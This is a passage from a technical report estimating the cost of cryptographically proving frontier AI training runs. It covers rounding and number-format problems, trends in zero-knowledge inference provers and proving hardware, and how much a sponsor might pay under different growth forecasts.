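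The paper's own total is higher still. It puts an exact check of one step of Llama 3.1 405B, on 2,048 tokens, at 5.5×10^18 constraints. The matrix sizes it lists give a lower number:

1. The seven weight matrices in a layer hold 3.19 billion weights, and 126 layers hold 4.0×10^11.
2. The forward pass uses each weight once per token, which makes 8.2×10^14 multiply-adds.
3. The backward pass takes twice as many, for a total of 2.5×10^15.
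4. At 90 constraints each, that is 2.2×10^17 constraints.

Attention and the output layer add only about 3%, so the published total appears to be too high by a factor of 25. Checking a sample of entries then reduces the work by a factor of about 8,500, not the paper's 82,000. Exact proofs are still impractical after this correction, since one GPU would need 7,000 years to prove the step.

Most of this extra proving work comes from losing sumcheck's shortcut for large matrices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to cut the 90 constraints to between 30 and 50, a threefold reduction at best. In the informal experiment mentioned earlier, exact floating-point arithmetic was only ten times slower to prove than whole-number arithmetic, probably because the experiment handled one token at a time. Each weight is then used in only one multiplication, so the shortcut would save little work.

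### Training in whole numbers

*Sable* (2026), a proof system for language-model inference, avoids the mismatch by using an exactly defined function on whole numbers, which the company must also run for its customers. A developer could do the same in training. Whole numbers add up to the same sum in any order, so the fast checks would work, and the verifier would know exactly what the real run computed.

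Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add the products in 32 bits. Each product has a magnitude of at most 16,384. The longest sums in the forward pass of a Llama 3.1 405B layer have 53,248 terms, so they stay below 900 million, within the 32-bit limit of 2.1 billion. A gradient summed over millions of tokens could overflow, but the developer could add it up in blocks of about 131,000 tokens and combine the blocks in a wider format. The proof works modulo a prime, so it also needs range checks to stop a prover from substituting one number for another that is equal modulo that prime. For example, 15 and 1 are equal modulo 7.

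Eight bits may be too few for all of training. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that no frontier model used 8-bit whole numbers throughout pre-training. A developer could build 16-bit numbers from two 8-bit halves, but each multiplication would then take four 8-bit ones. If 8-bit multiplications run twice as fast as 16-bit floating-point ones, the matrix products would take about twice as long. This would add up to $14 million to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run, which is little compared with the cost of a full proof but far exceeds a verification budget of 10%.

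The rest of the model would have to change too. Llama 3.1 405B computes about 66 million attention scores per token, and each goes through an exponential function. At the paper's 250 constraints for an exact 32-bit exponential, proving the exponentials alone would take about 4.6 GPU-hours per token, or 2.7 million times the 6 milliseconds it takes to train on that token. The developer would need whole-number versions of attention, normalisation and the optimiser, and would have to show that a frontier model still learns well with them.

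Developers are moving to smaller floating-point formats rather than to whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention an industry trend towards 8-bit and 4-bit floating point (FP8 and FP4), without giving figures. FP8 doesn't solve the problem, because sums of its products still need rounding. In its common version, the largest product is about 5×10^10 times the smallest, but a 32-bit floating-point sum has only 24 significant bits.

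FP4 comes closer to avoiding rounding. Its values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, so every product is a multiple of 0.25 and at most 36 in size. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold a sum of 53,248 such products exactly, in any order, if the chip keeps all 24 bits of precision. But FP4 training normally gives each small block of numbers its own scale, and the chip still rounds when it adds the blocks together. With blocks of 32 numbers, the prover would have at best 1/32 as many roundings to reproduce, but the overhead would still be more than 500 million. The trend towards fewer bits is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training will become easy to prove.

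### Proving a close copy

Most systems use only whole numbers in the proof. *Certified but Private* (2026), a paper on proving guarantees about neural networks, does this because most existing zero-knowledge proofs can't handle real numbers. For example, multiplying by a scale of 2^16 turns 0.5 into 32,768. The product of two scaled numbers has a scale of 2^32, so the prover divides the result by 2^16 and rounds it. In a matrix product, the prover can do this once per output instead of once per addition, which keeps the proof practical to compute.

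If a developer trained in floating point and then proved a separate fixed-point run, the verifier would know that the declared procedure produced the fixed-point model, but not how the developer made the model it sells. The two models could differ considerably, because each training step starts from the weights left by the last and so carries rounding differences forward. Even after training, rounding can invalidate many safety proofs that treat a network's arithmetic as exact, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

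A stronger design would restart the fixed-point copy from the real weights at every step. The developer commits to the real weights before and after the step, then proves that a fixed-point step from the earlier weights ends within a stated distance of the later ones. Rounding errors can't build up unnoticed, and the proof applies to the real model. But a dishonest developer can move the weights the full permitted distance from the fixed-point result at every step.

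A tolerance of 1% on Llama 3.1 405B's typical peak update of 8×10^-5 allows an extra 8×10^-7 per step. At that rate, the developer could move a weight by 0.01, the distance assumed earlier for swapping in another model, in 12,500 steps, or about 1% of the run. Even a full proof could therefore miss the swap, unless ordinary training moved the weights back. A tighter tolerance would help, but honest runs might then fail. AdamW divides each update by the size of the weight's recent gradients, so a small rounding error can change the update a lot when those gradients are tiny.

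The prover could also apply the tolerance to each matrix product. It would convert the GPU's actual inputs to whole numbers without loss, prove their exact product with sumcheck, and show that each of the GPU's outputs lies within the expected rounding error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each operation on such long numbers takes about 121 times as much work as one on the numbers a fast prover uses. Multiplying the central estimate of 10^4 by 121 gives roughly 10^6, which is probably an upper limit if the rest of the proof stays in ordinary fixed point. The verifier would know that every product in the real run was correct to within rounding error, but a cheater could still choose the direction of the errors.

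### Sumcheck with a margin of error

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) lets the prover and verifier use approximate arithmetic throughout. In each round, the verifier accepts two values if they differ by no more than a tolerance δ. The protocol shows that a claimed sum is within a larger distance Δ of the true sum. If Δ is much larger than δ, the verifier will probably reject a claim that is wrong by more than Δ.

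The distance has to be larger because a cheater can make gradual progress. In exact sumcheck, a false claim either survives a round by luck or stays false. In the approximate version, the cheater can shrink the error a little in each round until it falls below δ. The probability that a false claim passes is at most

vd/|S| + 2^v × ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c).

Here v is the number of rounds, d is the degree of the polynomial, |S| is the number of points from which the verifier draws its challenges, and c is about 4 for d = 2 when the protocol uses complex numbers. One entry of a matrix product with 16,384 terms needs 14 rounds. If each part of the formula may contribute up to a quarter, the verifier catches a false claim at least half the time, but Δ has to be about 2^67 times δ. The prover therefore needs about 67 more bits of accuracy in the proof than the verifier requires in the answer, and a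 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant bits.

Bitan and colleagues give a similar example for a sum of 2^30 terms, using a tighter calculation. The proof needs 111 extra bits to catch a false claim half the time, and 227 to reduce a cheater's chance of success to one in a billion. The training itself could stay in low precision, because only the proof needs the extra bits. A few machine words can hold them.

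The protocol can't yet check a whole matrix product. With approximate arithmetic, comparing two matrices at one random point is unreliable, because they can differ greatly in one entry and still nearly agree at that point. For a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, the method multiplies an error in one entry by 28 random numbers. If those numbers are between 0 and 1, about a trillionth of the error typically remains. Using complex numbers makes this case less severe, but Bitan and colleagues say that no useful general bound exists for polynomials in many variables, and they leave the extension to layered computations for future work.

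A short, secret proof would also need commitments that remain secure under approximation. Without a live verifier, a cheater could retry each round in private until the error shrank. Bitan and colleagues have not built a prover, so its speed is unknown. If researchers solve these problems, the verifier would know that sums from the real run were correct within a stated margin. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope the method will reduce the main overhead of their sampled proofs by a factor of 10 to 100.

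### Making a run repeatable

A prover that can't store every intermediate value has to repeat parts of the run, and hashes from the original run match only if every bit is the same. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured what this costs on eight H100s training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters:

| Text length | Ordinary step | Repeatable step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
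| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time goes to the backward pass through attention, which takes 23–82% longer when the GPU has to add numbers in a fixed order. Other matrix products add about 0.8% to the step, and communication adds almost nothing. The slowdown grows with text length, so it could exceed 8.2% for models that train on longer texts.

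The test also used a simple way of dividing the model among GPUs. Frontier runs often split individual matrices across the GPUs in one machine, which then add up their partial results. Nvidia's software doesn't fix the order of these additions for messages above 128 megabytes. At Llama 3.1 405B's width, one layer's output for 8,192 tokens takes up 268 megabytes. The settings that fix the order reduce bandwidth by 64% or 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the 64% loss could lengthen a training step by 6–10%, or by much less if the GPUs keep computing while they communicate. They propose new software that fixes the order of addition, but have not yet tested it in a full training run.

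Repeating a run on a different type of GPU is harder, because each type divides the work differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that models trained on three types of Nvidia GPU diverged even with the same software, the same random seed and settings meant to make runs repeatable. They got identical results by calculating in 64 bits, rounding to 32 and recording the rounding direction whenever two GPUs might round differently. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, and AI chips run 64-bit arithmetic far more slowly than the 16-bit formats used for frontier training.

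Arun and colleagues' software, which fixes the order of operations instead, adds less than 30% to the time for large matrix products, compared with the 60% reported earlier for training a whole model. A developer who expects an audit years later would have to accept such a slowdown from the start or keep enough of the original GPUs to repeat the work.

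## How fast proving software and hardware are improving

Proofs of complete training steps are too few to show a trend, and the newest are no faster than the best one from 2023. Researchers and companies have put far more work into proving inference, and their progress is the best evidence of how quickly the overhead of proving training could fall.

### The record for inference

In January 2023, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Intelligence*, timed six proof systems on small networks. They put the slowdown at around 1,000, but noze points out that two of their timings, 0.6 seconds to prove a pass that took 0.008 seconds, give a ratio of only 75. That is too loose a starting point for a trend. Results for language models followed from 2024:

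| System | Date | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time or speed | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 2024 | GPT-2 | not given | CPU | over an hour | – |
| zkLLM | 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30 |
| zkGPT | August 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million | about 32 | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | 5,500 |
| DeepProve (company figure) | May 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million | varies | CPU server | 174 tokens a minute | 2,800 |
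| Attestable (company figure) | August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 16,000 | H100 | 53 tokens a second | 0.61 |
| FlashProve (company figure) | 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| *Sable* (company figure) | November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |

A picosecond is a trillionth of a second. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* inferred the 32-token figure for zkGPT from the size of zkGPT's matrices. The survey also lists zkAgent, another CPU prover for GPT-2, at 0.30 seconds per token, slightly faster than DeepProve. The series excludes the GPU times for GPT-2 in *NanoZK* (2026) because they are projections from CPU tests on much narrower networks.

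Four of the seven rows come from companies, and outsiders can check some of them more fully than others. The survey's researchers ran DeepProve themselves on a small Gemma model and got 57 tokens a minute, compared with the 64 Lagrange had reported. MoonMath.ai, the company behind *Sable*, has published its code and the scripts for every measurement. FlashProve comes from Anthropic, and its numbers here are the ones *Sable* cites for comparison.

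Outsiders couldn't check Attestable's result when it appeared, but it looks more plausible now that two other companies have reached similar speeds, one of them with public code. Attestable's prover handles 53 tokens a second on one text of 16,000 tokens and 77 on four texts of 4,000 tokens each, or 0.61 and 0.42 picoseconds per parameter per token. On texts of about the same lengths, *Sable* takes 0.75 and 0.48 picoseconds.

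### Fitting a rate

The 4,600-fold difference in the last column between May and August 2026 partly reflects different models and hardware. GPT-2 has 250 times fewer parameters than Gemma 4, and DeepProve's figure is for a CPU. Model size alone distorts the comparison. Per parameter and token, zkLLM looks 180 times faster than zkGPT, but on GPT-2 zkLLM takes 15.8 seconds and zkGPT takes 21.8.

Qu and colleagues report that zkGPT proves GPT-2 on CPUs about 185 times faster than ZKML does. This software gain is not a good basis for estimating a yearly rate, because it came from replacing one kind of proof system with another. The next gain was much smaller. Nine months later, DeepProve took about 0.34 seconds per token, half of zkGPT's 0.68, though the two were run on different machines.

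Gailly and colleagues claim a larger gain for DeepProve, of 20 to 60 times over earlier systems. Much of that gain probably comes from proving a whole generated answer at once, whereas earlier systems would have to prove the growing text again for each new token. Training doesn't benefit from this because it already processes all the tokens of a text in one pass.

zkLLM and FlashProve are the best pair for fitting a trend because both run on a single data-centre GPU, keep the weights secret, and prove models with more than ten billion active parameters.

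1. For each parameter and token, the model does 2 FLOP and zkLLM needs 30.2 picoseconds. It therefore proves 6.6×10^10 FLOP per second, an overhead of about 1,900 at an A100's normal speed.
2. FlashProve needs 0.56 picoseconds, so it proves 3.6×10^12 FLOP per second. At an H100's normal speed, the overhead is about 110.
3. The overhead fell by a factor of 17.
4. If the two results are two and a half years apart, that is a factor of 3.1 a year.

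zkLLM dates from 2024, and counting from the start or the end of that year moves the rate to about 2.7 or 4. The match is also imperfect. FlashProve's texts are half as long, which makes attention cheaper, while its model uses only a small part of its weights on each token, which makes proving dearer. The overhead of 110 itself seems about right. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites a proving time per GPU of 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary inference server needs to read the prompt.

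Proving became 54 times faster between the two systems, but the overhead fell only 17-fold because the H100 also trains about 3.2 times as fast as the A100. A new chip lowers the overhead only if it speeds up proving more than training. The H100 sped up training more, and by the earlier estimate, moving the same prover from an A100 to an H100 roughly doubles the overhead. Better software must therefore have reduced the overhead about 34-fold, or 4.1-fold a year.

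### Gains that come only once

A prover can move from CPU to GPU only once, and the best ones have already done so. The move doesn't always help. In the survey's tests, DeepProve took 1.2 seconds per token on an A100 GPU for a text of 1,024 tokens, and about 1.05 seconds per token on 24 CPU threads for a text half as long. In the survey's tests of separate operations, GPU speedups over CPUs ranged from 1.7 times to roughly a thousand times.

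Several of the largest protocol gains are also one-off. For example, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) checks a whole matrix product together, which cuts the constraints for multiplying an *a* × *n* matrix by an *n* × *b* matrix from *abn* to about *an* + *nb*. With 2,048 tokens and a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix, that is about 1,800 times fewer. The remaining constraints number roughly one per matrix entry, so nobody can repeat a saving of that size on the same product.

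zkGPT made a similar saving on division, square roots and exponentials. Older systems imitated these functions with hundreds or thousands of additions and multiplications. In zkGPT the prover supplies the answer and proves that it is right. To show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 after rounding down, for instance, it is enough to show that 17 − 5 × 3 lies between 0 and 4. One range check replaces the whole calculation, and a prover can't do much better than one check per operation.

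Proving also became faster by using smaller numbers. zkLLM commits with elliptic curves, which require arithmetic on numbers of about 256 bits. A GPU works on 32-bit words, so the simplest way to multiply two numbers of that size takes 64 word multiplications. *Sable* works modulo a 31-bit prime, so each multiplication usually takes one word multiplication plus a reduction. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime. Both commit with hashes and error-correcting codes instead of elliptic curves.

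It is unclear how much of the 34-fold gain came from this change. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that switching the proof of one transformer block from elliptic curves to hashes and a 31-bit prime cut proving time by only a third, but that prover spent most of its time on other work.

Ordinary engineering can continue for longer, though its gains are smaller. *Sable* cut its proving time for the same 4,096 tokens from 133 seconds to 92, mainly by keeping the GPU from waiting for the CPU. The survey tested four sensible changes to zkLLM's code, but the proving time for one layer only fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0, because two of the changes slowed it down almost as much as the other two sped it up.

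### What training could take over today

No prover for complete training steps uses the methods behind the 2026 inference results. The central estimate of 10^4 for the starting overhead is based on provers from the zkLLM generation, so training stands to gain a lot from the newer methods. The size of that gain follows from the number of values that *Sable* commits to.

1. For 16,384 tokens, one long text needs 2.8×10^11 more committed values than four short ones, and it has 2.6×10^11 more attention scores. Each score therefore costs about 1.1 values.
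2. After subtracting attention, the prover commits to about 44 values per token for each layer and unit of width.
3. For Llama 3.1 405B with texts of 8,192 tokens, that makes 1.6×10^8 values per token in the forward pass. If the backward pass needs twice as many, a training step needs about 5×10^8 per token.
4. The prover handles about 1.4×10^9 values per second, so it would need 0.35 seconds per token. An H100 trains on a token in 6 milliseconds, so the overhead is about 60.

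The third step is a guess about the backward pass, which nobody has written for this kind of prover. The fourth step treats the RTX PRO 6000 as equal to an H100 for proving, as *Sable* does in its cost model.

The real overhead would be higher. *Sable* uses 8-bit numbers as inputs to its matrix products, and even for inference the resulting model's perplexity is 8.3% higher than the original's. By the paper's estimate, using 12 bits for just the queries and keys in attention would lengthen the proof by 30% at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384. Training would need extra bits in more places.

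The proof is 135 megabytes, so a prover would have to compress it before joining it to others. According to the paper, the first layer of compression takes about 10% of the proving time. The proof is also not zero-knowledge, but making it so might add little work. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to this family of proof systems with about 3% more proving work, although VEIL's security argument has not been peer-reviewed.

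Allowing a factor of five for all this gives an overhead of about 300. Starting from FlashProve instead and applying the earlier corrections for longer texts, the backward pass and missing operations gives about 400. A training prover built with current methods might therefore have an overhead some 30 times lower than the central estimate of 10^4. A reduction of that size would take five years if the overhead halved every year. A forecast should count this gain only once, either as a lower starting value or as a jump when someone builds the prover.

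### Why Ethereum proofs are a poor guide

The best-known use of zkVMs is for Ethereum, a public blockchain. A zkVM can prove that every transaction in a block follows the rules, so other computers don't have to rerun them. Several companies compete to do this quickly and cheaply, and a falling price per block can look like a general measure of progress in proving.

The price of proving a block is a weak guide to the price of proving training because the computations differ. A zkVM proves a program one instruction at a time, and for each instruction it must show which values the processor read and where it wrote the result. Multiplying two n × n matrices this way takes on the order of n³ instructions, which loses the shortcut that sumcheck offers. Developers can add a special circuit for matrix products, but then they are using methods that inference provers already have. Blocks also contain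 many hashes and digital signatures, and special circuits for those don't help prove a neural network's computation.

Inference provers and zkVMs share some steps, such as encoding data for a commitment, sumcheck and lookups. *Sable* compares its code for these steps with the GPU library of SP1, Succinct's zkVM. Encoding a batch of data took 10.2 milliseconds with SP1's library and 6.1 with *Sable*'s code. A sumcheck took 1.17 milliseconds with SP1's and 1.50 with *Sable*'s, although SP1's time leaves out some of the work. A large lookup layer took 3.54 milliseconds with SP1's and 3.28 with *Sable*'s. Inference provers have already caught up on these shared steps, so adding the Ethereum trend to theirs would count the same progress twice.

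### Chips designed for proving

Hardware researchers claim much larger gains than programmers do. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists twenty accelerators, including these:

| Design | Form | Claimed speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoCap | Custom chip, not built | 586 | 32-core CPU |
| zkSpeed | Custom chip, not built | 801 | CPU |
| UniZK | Custom chip, not built | 97 and 46 | CPU and GPU |
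| SZKP | Custom chip, not built | over 400 and 12 | CPU and GPU |
| LegoZK | Custom chip, simulated | 11 | V100, an older GPU |
| Hirner and colleagues | Programmable chip | up to 65 | Software on a CPU |
| TensorZKP | Existing GPU | 36 | Ordinary GPU code |

NoCap and zkSpeed are academic designs whose speeds are predicted from models of the chips. LegoZK's results come from simulation, according to the survey. Only the last two rows describe hardware that exists.

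A chip's speedup over a CPU is a poor guide to its speedup over a GPU. UniZK's reported speedups over each imply that its GPU baseline was only twice as fast as its CPU baseline, while SZKP's imply a factor of at least 33. Dividing NoCap's speedup over a CPU by these ratios gives a speedup over a GPU of anywhere from 18 to 280 times.

The designs were also not made for language models. Nine of the twenty mainly speed up two operations that older proof systems relied on, and none concentrates on lookups. Only three were tested on neural networks, all of them image networks. zkSpeed speeds up elliptic-curve commitments, which FlashProve and *Sable* no longer use. A chip takes years to design and manufacture, and cryptographers may switch to a different kind of proof in that time.

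Speeding up one operation also speeds up the whole proof by a smaller factor. A system called Chimera made sumcheck 8 times faster but the complete proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster, which means that sumcheck had taken between a quarter and a half of the time. In the survey's tests of zkLLM on 2,048 tokens, recomputing the model's intermediate values in the proof system's arithmetic took 44% of the time. A chip that did everything else instantly would make that prover only 2.3 times faster.

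Memory bandwidth also limits how much a custom chip could speed up proving. In *Sable*, the largest rounds of the lookup proof already use 83–88% of the GPU's memory bandwidth. A custom chip with the same memory could speed up those rounds by at most a fifth, unless it kept more of the data on the chip. Other parts of the prover are limited by arithmetic, and a custom chip could speed those up much more.

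Finally, the chip has to beat future AI chips. Suppose a company builds a prover chip ten times as fast as today's GPUs, but AI chips become 3.2 times faster in the meantime, as they did between the A100 and the H100. The overhead then falls only threefold.

Provers could keep up with AI hardware by using the part of the GPU that improves fastest. TensorZKP does its arithmetic on tensor cores, the units built for AI's matrix products, and MORPH does the same on Google's AI chips. If that works for complete proofs of language models, provers will benefit from most future gains in AI hardware, and the overhead will at least stop rising with each generation.

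### What could end the trend

*Sable* has little room to get faster within its present design. Before writing the prover, its developer estimated the proving time from the number of committed values and lookups and the speed of the hardware. The real prover took 2.5 times as long as the estimate for 4,096 tokens and 1.6 times as long for 16,384. Better code could close that gap, which would reduce the overhead relative to the company's own inference engine from 41–50 times to 20–26 times. Going further would require fewer committed values per token, a commitment that takes less computation, or different hardware.

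Reducing the overhead below 1 is harder. The prover can't store all the intermediate values, so it has to repeat the training run to recover them, which costs as much as the run itself. A sponsor who will pay only 10% of the training cost could therefore never fund a full proof, however fast the cryptography became.

The only way to get below that barrier is to commit to the values as the GPUs produce them during training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* suggests combining a number format that the proof can use directly with network cards that commit to data as it moves between machines, but neither exists for a full proof.

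### Whether AI agents will speed it up

AI agents could shorten the time needed to invent and check new protocols. So far, most of the evidence is about checking. Dalal had Anthropic's Claude formalise VEIL's main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. VEIL relies on thirty pages of new arguments. Dalal considers the formalisation strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for peer review.

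A much larger test was to formalise Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 129 pages. Anthropic notes that a community effort to do this had been under way since 2024. According to SiliconANGLE, the company's researchers completed the formalisation in 11 days with an internal model, which ran several dozen agents and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A first attempt had failed, and the second succeeded only with a tool that helped the agents choose their next step.

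Faster checking would help, because mistakes in a new protocol can go unnoticed for years, which makes developers cautious about adopting it. But both examples started from arguments people had already written, so they don't show that agents can find a protocol that commits to a tenth as many values.

Agents may do better at engineering. *Sable*'s developer lists seven optimisations that he removed because they brought no gain. Agents can try many such changes and discard the failures, since a program can test both the speed and the correctness of the result. The present design limits the gain to a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. The same agents could also make ordinary training faster, which would push the overhead back up.

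### Yearly rates

The following values of g, the yearly factor in the earlier formulas, are judgements based on this evidence. A value below 1 means the overhead rises. The values describe progress after training provers have caught up with inference provers.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Hardware, relative to AI chips | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both together | 1.0 | 2 | 6 |

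For software, the high rate is a factor of 4.1 a year, the same as the improvement from zkLLM to FlashProve. To sustain it, cryptographers would have to keep finding changes as large as the move away from 256-bit numbers, perhaps with the help of AI agents. The central rate is the square root of that, about a factor of 2 a year, on the assumption that half of the past progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from one-time steps. The low rate is based on engineers doubling the speed of current designs over about three years, with later ideas bringing no faster improvement.

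For hardware, the low rate is based on the change from the A100 to the H100, when the overhead doubled in about two and a half years because the newer chip sped up AI more than proving. Under the central rate, proving keeps pace with AI hardware, either because provers use tensor cores or because a custom chip offsets AI hardware's growing lead. The high rate is equivalent to a tenfold gain over AI chips in about six years. That would require a manufactured chip that speeds up the whole proof of a language model, and no published design has reached that stage.

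## Which run must be proved and how much may be spent on it

Even with the same progress in cryptography, the date when a frontier-scale run could be proved varies widely with which run a sponsor wants proved and how much it will pay. "A frontier-scale run" can mean a run of fixed size, such as 10^25 FLOP, the largest run of the year, or the smallest run that still produces a model of a given capability. If the overhead halves every year, as in the central case above, proving a run of 10^25 FLOP gets steadily cheaper, but proving the largest run of the year gets more expensive because training compute grows faster than the overhead falls.

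### A fixed threshold

A law or treaty can set a training threshold in FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set thresholds. These four ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and three of them also require licensing or monitoring for smaller runs, starting at 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP. At an overhead of 10^4, proving a run at the strictest limit, 10^24 FLOP, would cost $14 billion. A ban also limits the size of the runs that anyone would have to prove, because larger runs would be illegal.

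Each proof at a fixed threshold gets cheaper over time, but a regulator needs more of them. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025, or growth of 1.6-fold a year. If one budget covers all proofs, that growth roughly cancels the savings from cheaper chips. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run to date would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year, but those runs keep getting larger.

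### The largest run of the day

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Another year of fivefold growth would take the record to about 2.5×10^27 FLOP.

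The record may be out of date. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) listed Grok 4 among the largest models in December 2025, and no larger run was known by mid-2026. Either growth in training compute has slowed or developers have stopped publishing enough to estimate it. According to a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that growth has slowed. But larger runs are physically possible, since a one-gigawatt data centre could train a model with about 3×10^27 FLOP.

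Training compute may also grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, according to Epoch AI, because longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Without that third, measured on a logarithmic scale, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 2.9-fold. Chip supply is another limit, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. A 100-day run of 5×10^26 FLOP would occupy about 145,000 H100s, or 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If runs grew fivefold a year and supply 2.5-fold, a single run would need all the world's AI compute in less than seven years.

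### Why a fixed sum falls behind

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. If training runs grow fivefold a year while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, the cost of training rises 3.4-fold a year. A budget set as a share of that cost rises as fast as the proving bill, so the growth cancels out, as in the earlier formula. If the budget is a fixed sum, the bill can fall to meet it only if the overhead falls more than 3.4-fold a year.

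| Assumption | Yearly growth of the run | Yearly fall in the price of compute | The overhead must fall by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 5 | 1.49 | 3.4 a year |
| Slow growth, fast price fall | 4 | 1.66 | 2.4 a year |
| Fast growth, slow price fall | 6 | 1.36 | 4.4 a year |
| Runs stop getting longer | 2.9 | 1.49 | 2.0 a year |
| Runs grow only as fast as chip supply | 2.5 | 1.49 | 1.7 a year |
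| Rents rise 35% a year | 5 | 0.74 | 6.8 a year |

The last row shows the difference between buying chips and renting them. Epoch AI's trend uses purchase prices, which improved by 6% a year until mid-2024 and then by roughly a factor of two a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Rents have risen instead, and they have risen faster for chips newer than the H100. Between January and October 2026, rents rose 120% for Nvidia's B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable. Rents probably can't stay this far from the trend in purchase prices over the long term, but a sponsor who rents chips for one audit pays that year's price.

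The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if training compute grew fivefold a year until 2030, the largest models would use roughly 3,000 times more of it. If the proving overhead halved every year and chip prices followed their trend, each FLOP would become about 235 times cheaper to prove over five years. Proving the largest run would still cost about 13 times as much as at the start.

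This comparison leaves out the saving from scale described earlier. If a hundredfold larger run lowers the overhead 2.2- to 3.2-fold because its model is wider, fivefold growth lowers it about 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year. Better software and hardware would then have to supply a 2.3- to 2.6-fold improvement each year to keep the bill from rising. The central rate of 2 falls slightly short of this, so the bill would rise two- to threefold over the five years instead of 13-fold. The high rate of 6 is more than enough. Longer texts or models with sparse weights could cancel the saving, so it is safer not to count on it.

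### The smallest run with a given capability

Developers need less compute every year to reach the same capability, because their algorithms and data improve. A government worried about a particular danger might therefore want proofs for smaller runs as time passes. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold. The Epoch AI newsletter post gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Cankaya works, estimates that the required compute halves every two months.

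The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely disclose training compute and each benchmark stays useful for only a short time. Fitting a line to the few models that reach a given level of capability can give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold reduction in the compute needed in one year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses this method to check its own estimates, also finds a very wide range when it holds compute fixed and measures the gain in capability.

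Past rates of efficiency improvement may not apply to a shrinking run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the efficiency gained over a decade depends heavily on scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain, but for models trained with 10^16 FLOP the gain may have been about twentyfold. Most of the measured progress came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, a change that helps more in larger runs. These experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so their relevance to frontier models is uncertain, but they suggest that the compute needed for a fixed capability could fall more slowly as it reaches scales where the best methods help less.

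A sponsor with a fixed budget benefits greatly as the required compute falls, even at the low estimates. If the run shrinks tenfold in a year, it uses a narrower model, which raises the overhead 1.5- to 1.8-fold under the earlier scaling rule. The proving bill therefore falls about sixfold from the smaller run alone, and 17- to 20-fold a year if the overhead otherwise halves and chips follow their price trend. If the required compute only halves each year, the bill falls about fivefold a year under the same trends. A sponsor who pays a share of the training cost gains nothing from the smaller run, because its budget shrinks too.

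Part of the reduction may be misleading. Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The newsletter post gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute. A proof of the small run would leave out the teacher's training. If the verifier wanted that training proved too, most of the reduction would disappear.

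As training runs need less compute, they also become harder to find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that if algorithms keep improving, developers may eventually be able to train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer GPU. Proving such a run would cost little, but a government would not know whom to ask for the proof.

### What a sponsor might pay

The following limits use the earlier price of $14 million for 10^25 FLOP:

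| Spending limit | Highest affordable overhead | Sum for 10^25 FLOP | Sum for 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of training cost | 0.05 | $0.7 million | $35 million |
| Equal to training cost | 1 | $14 million | $700 million |
| 100 times training cost | 100 | $1.4 billion | $70 billion |
| 1,000 times training cost | 1,000 | $14 billion | $700 billion |

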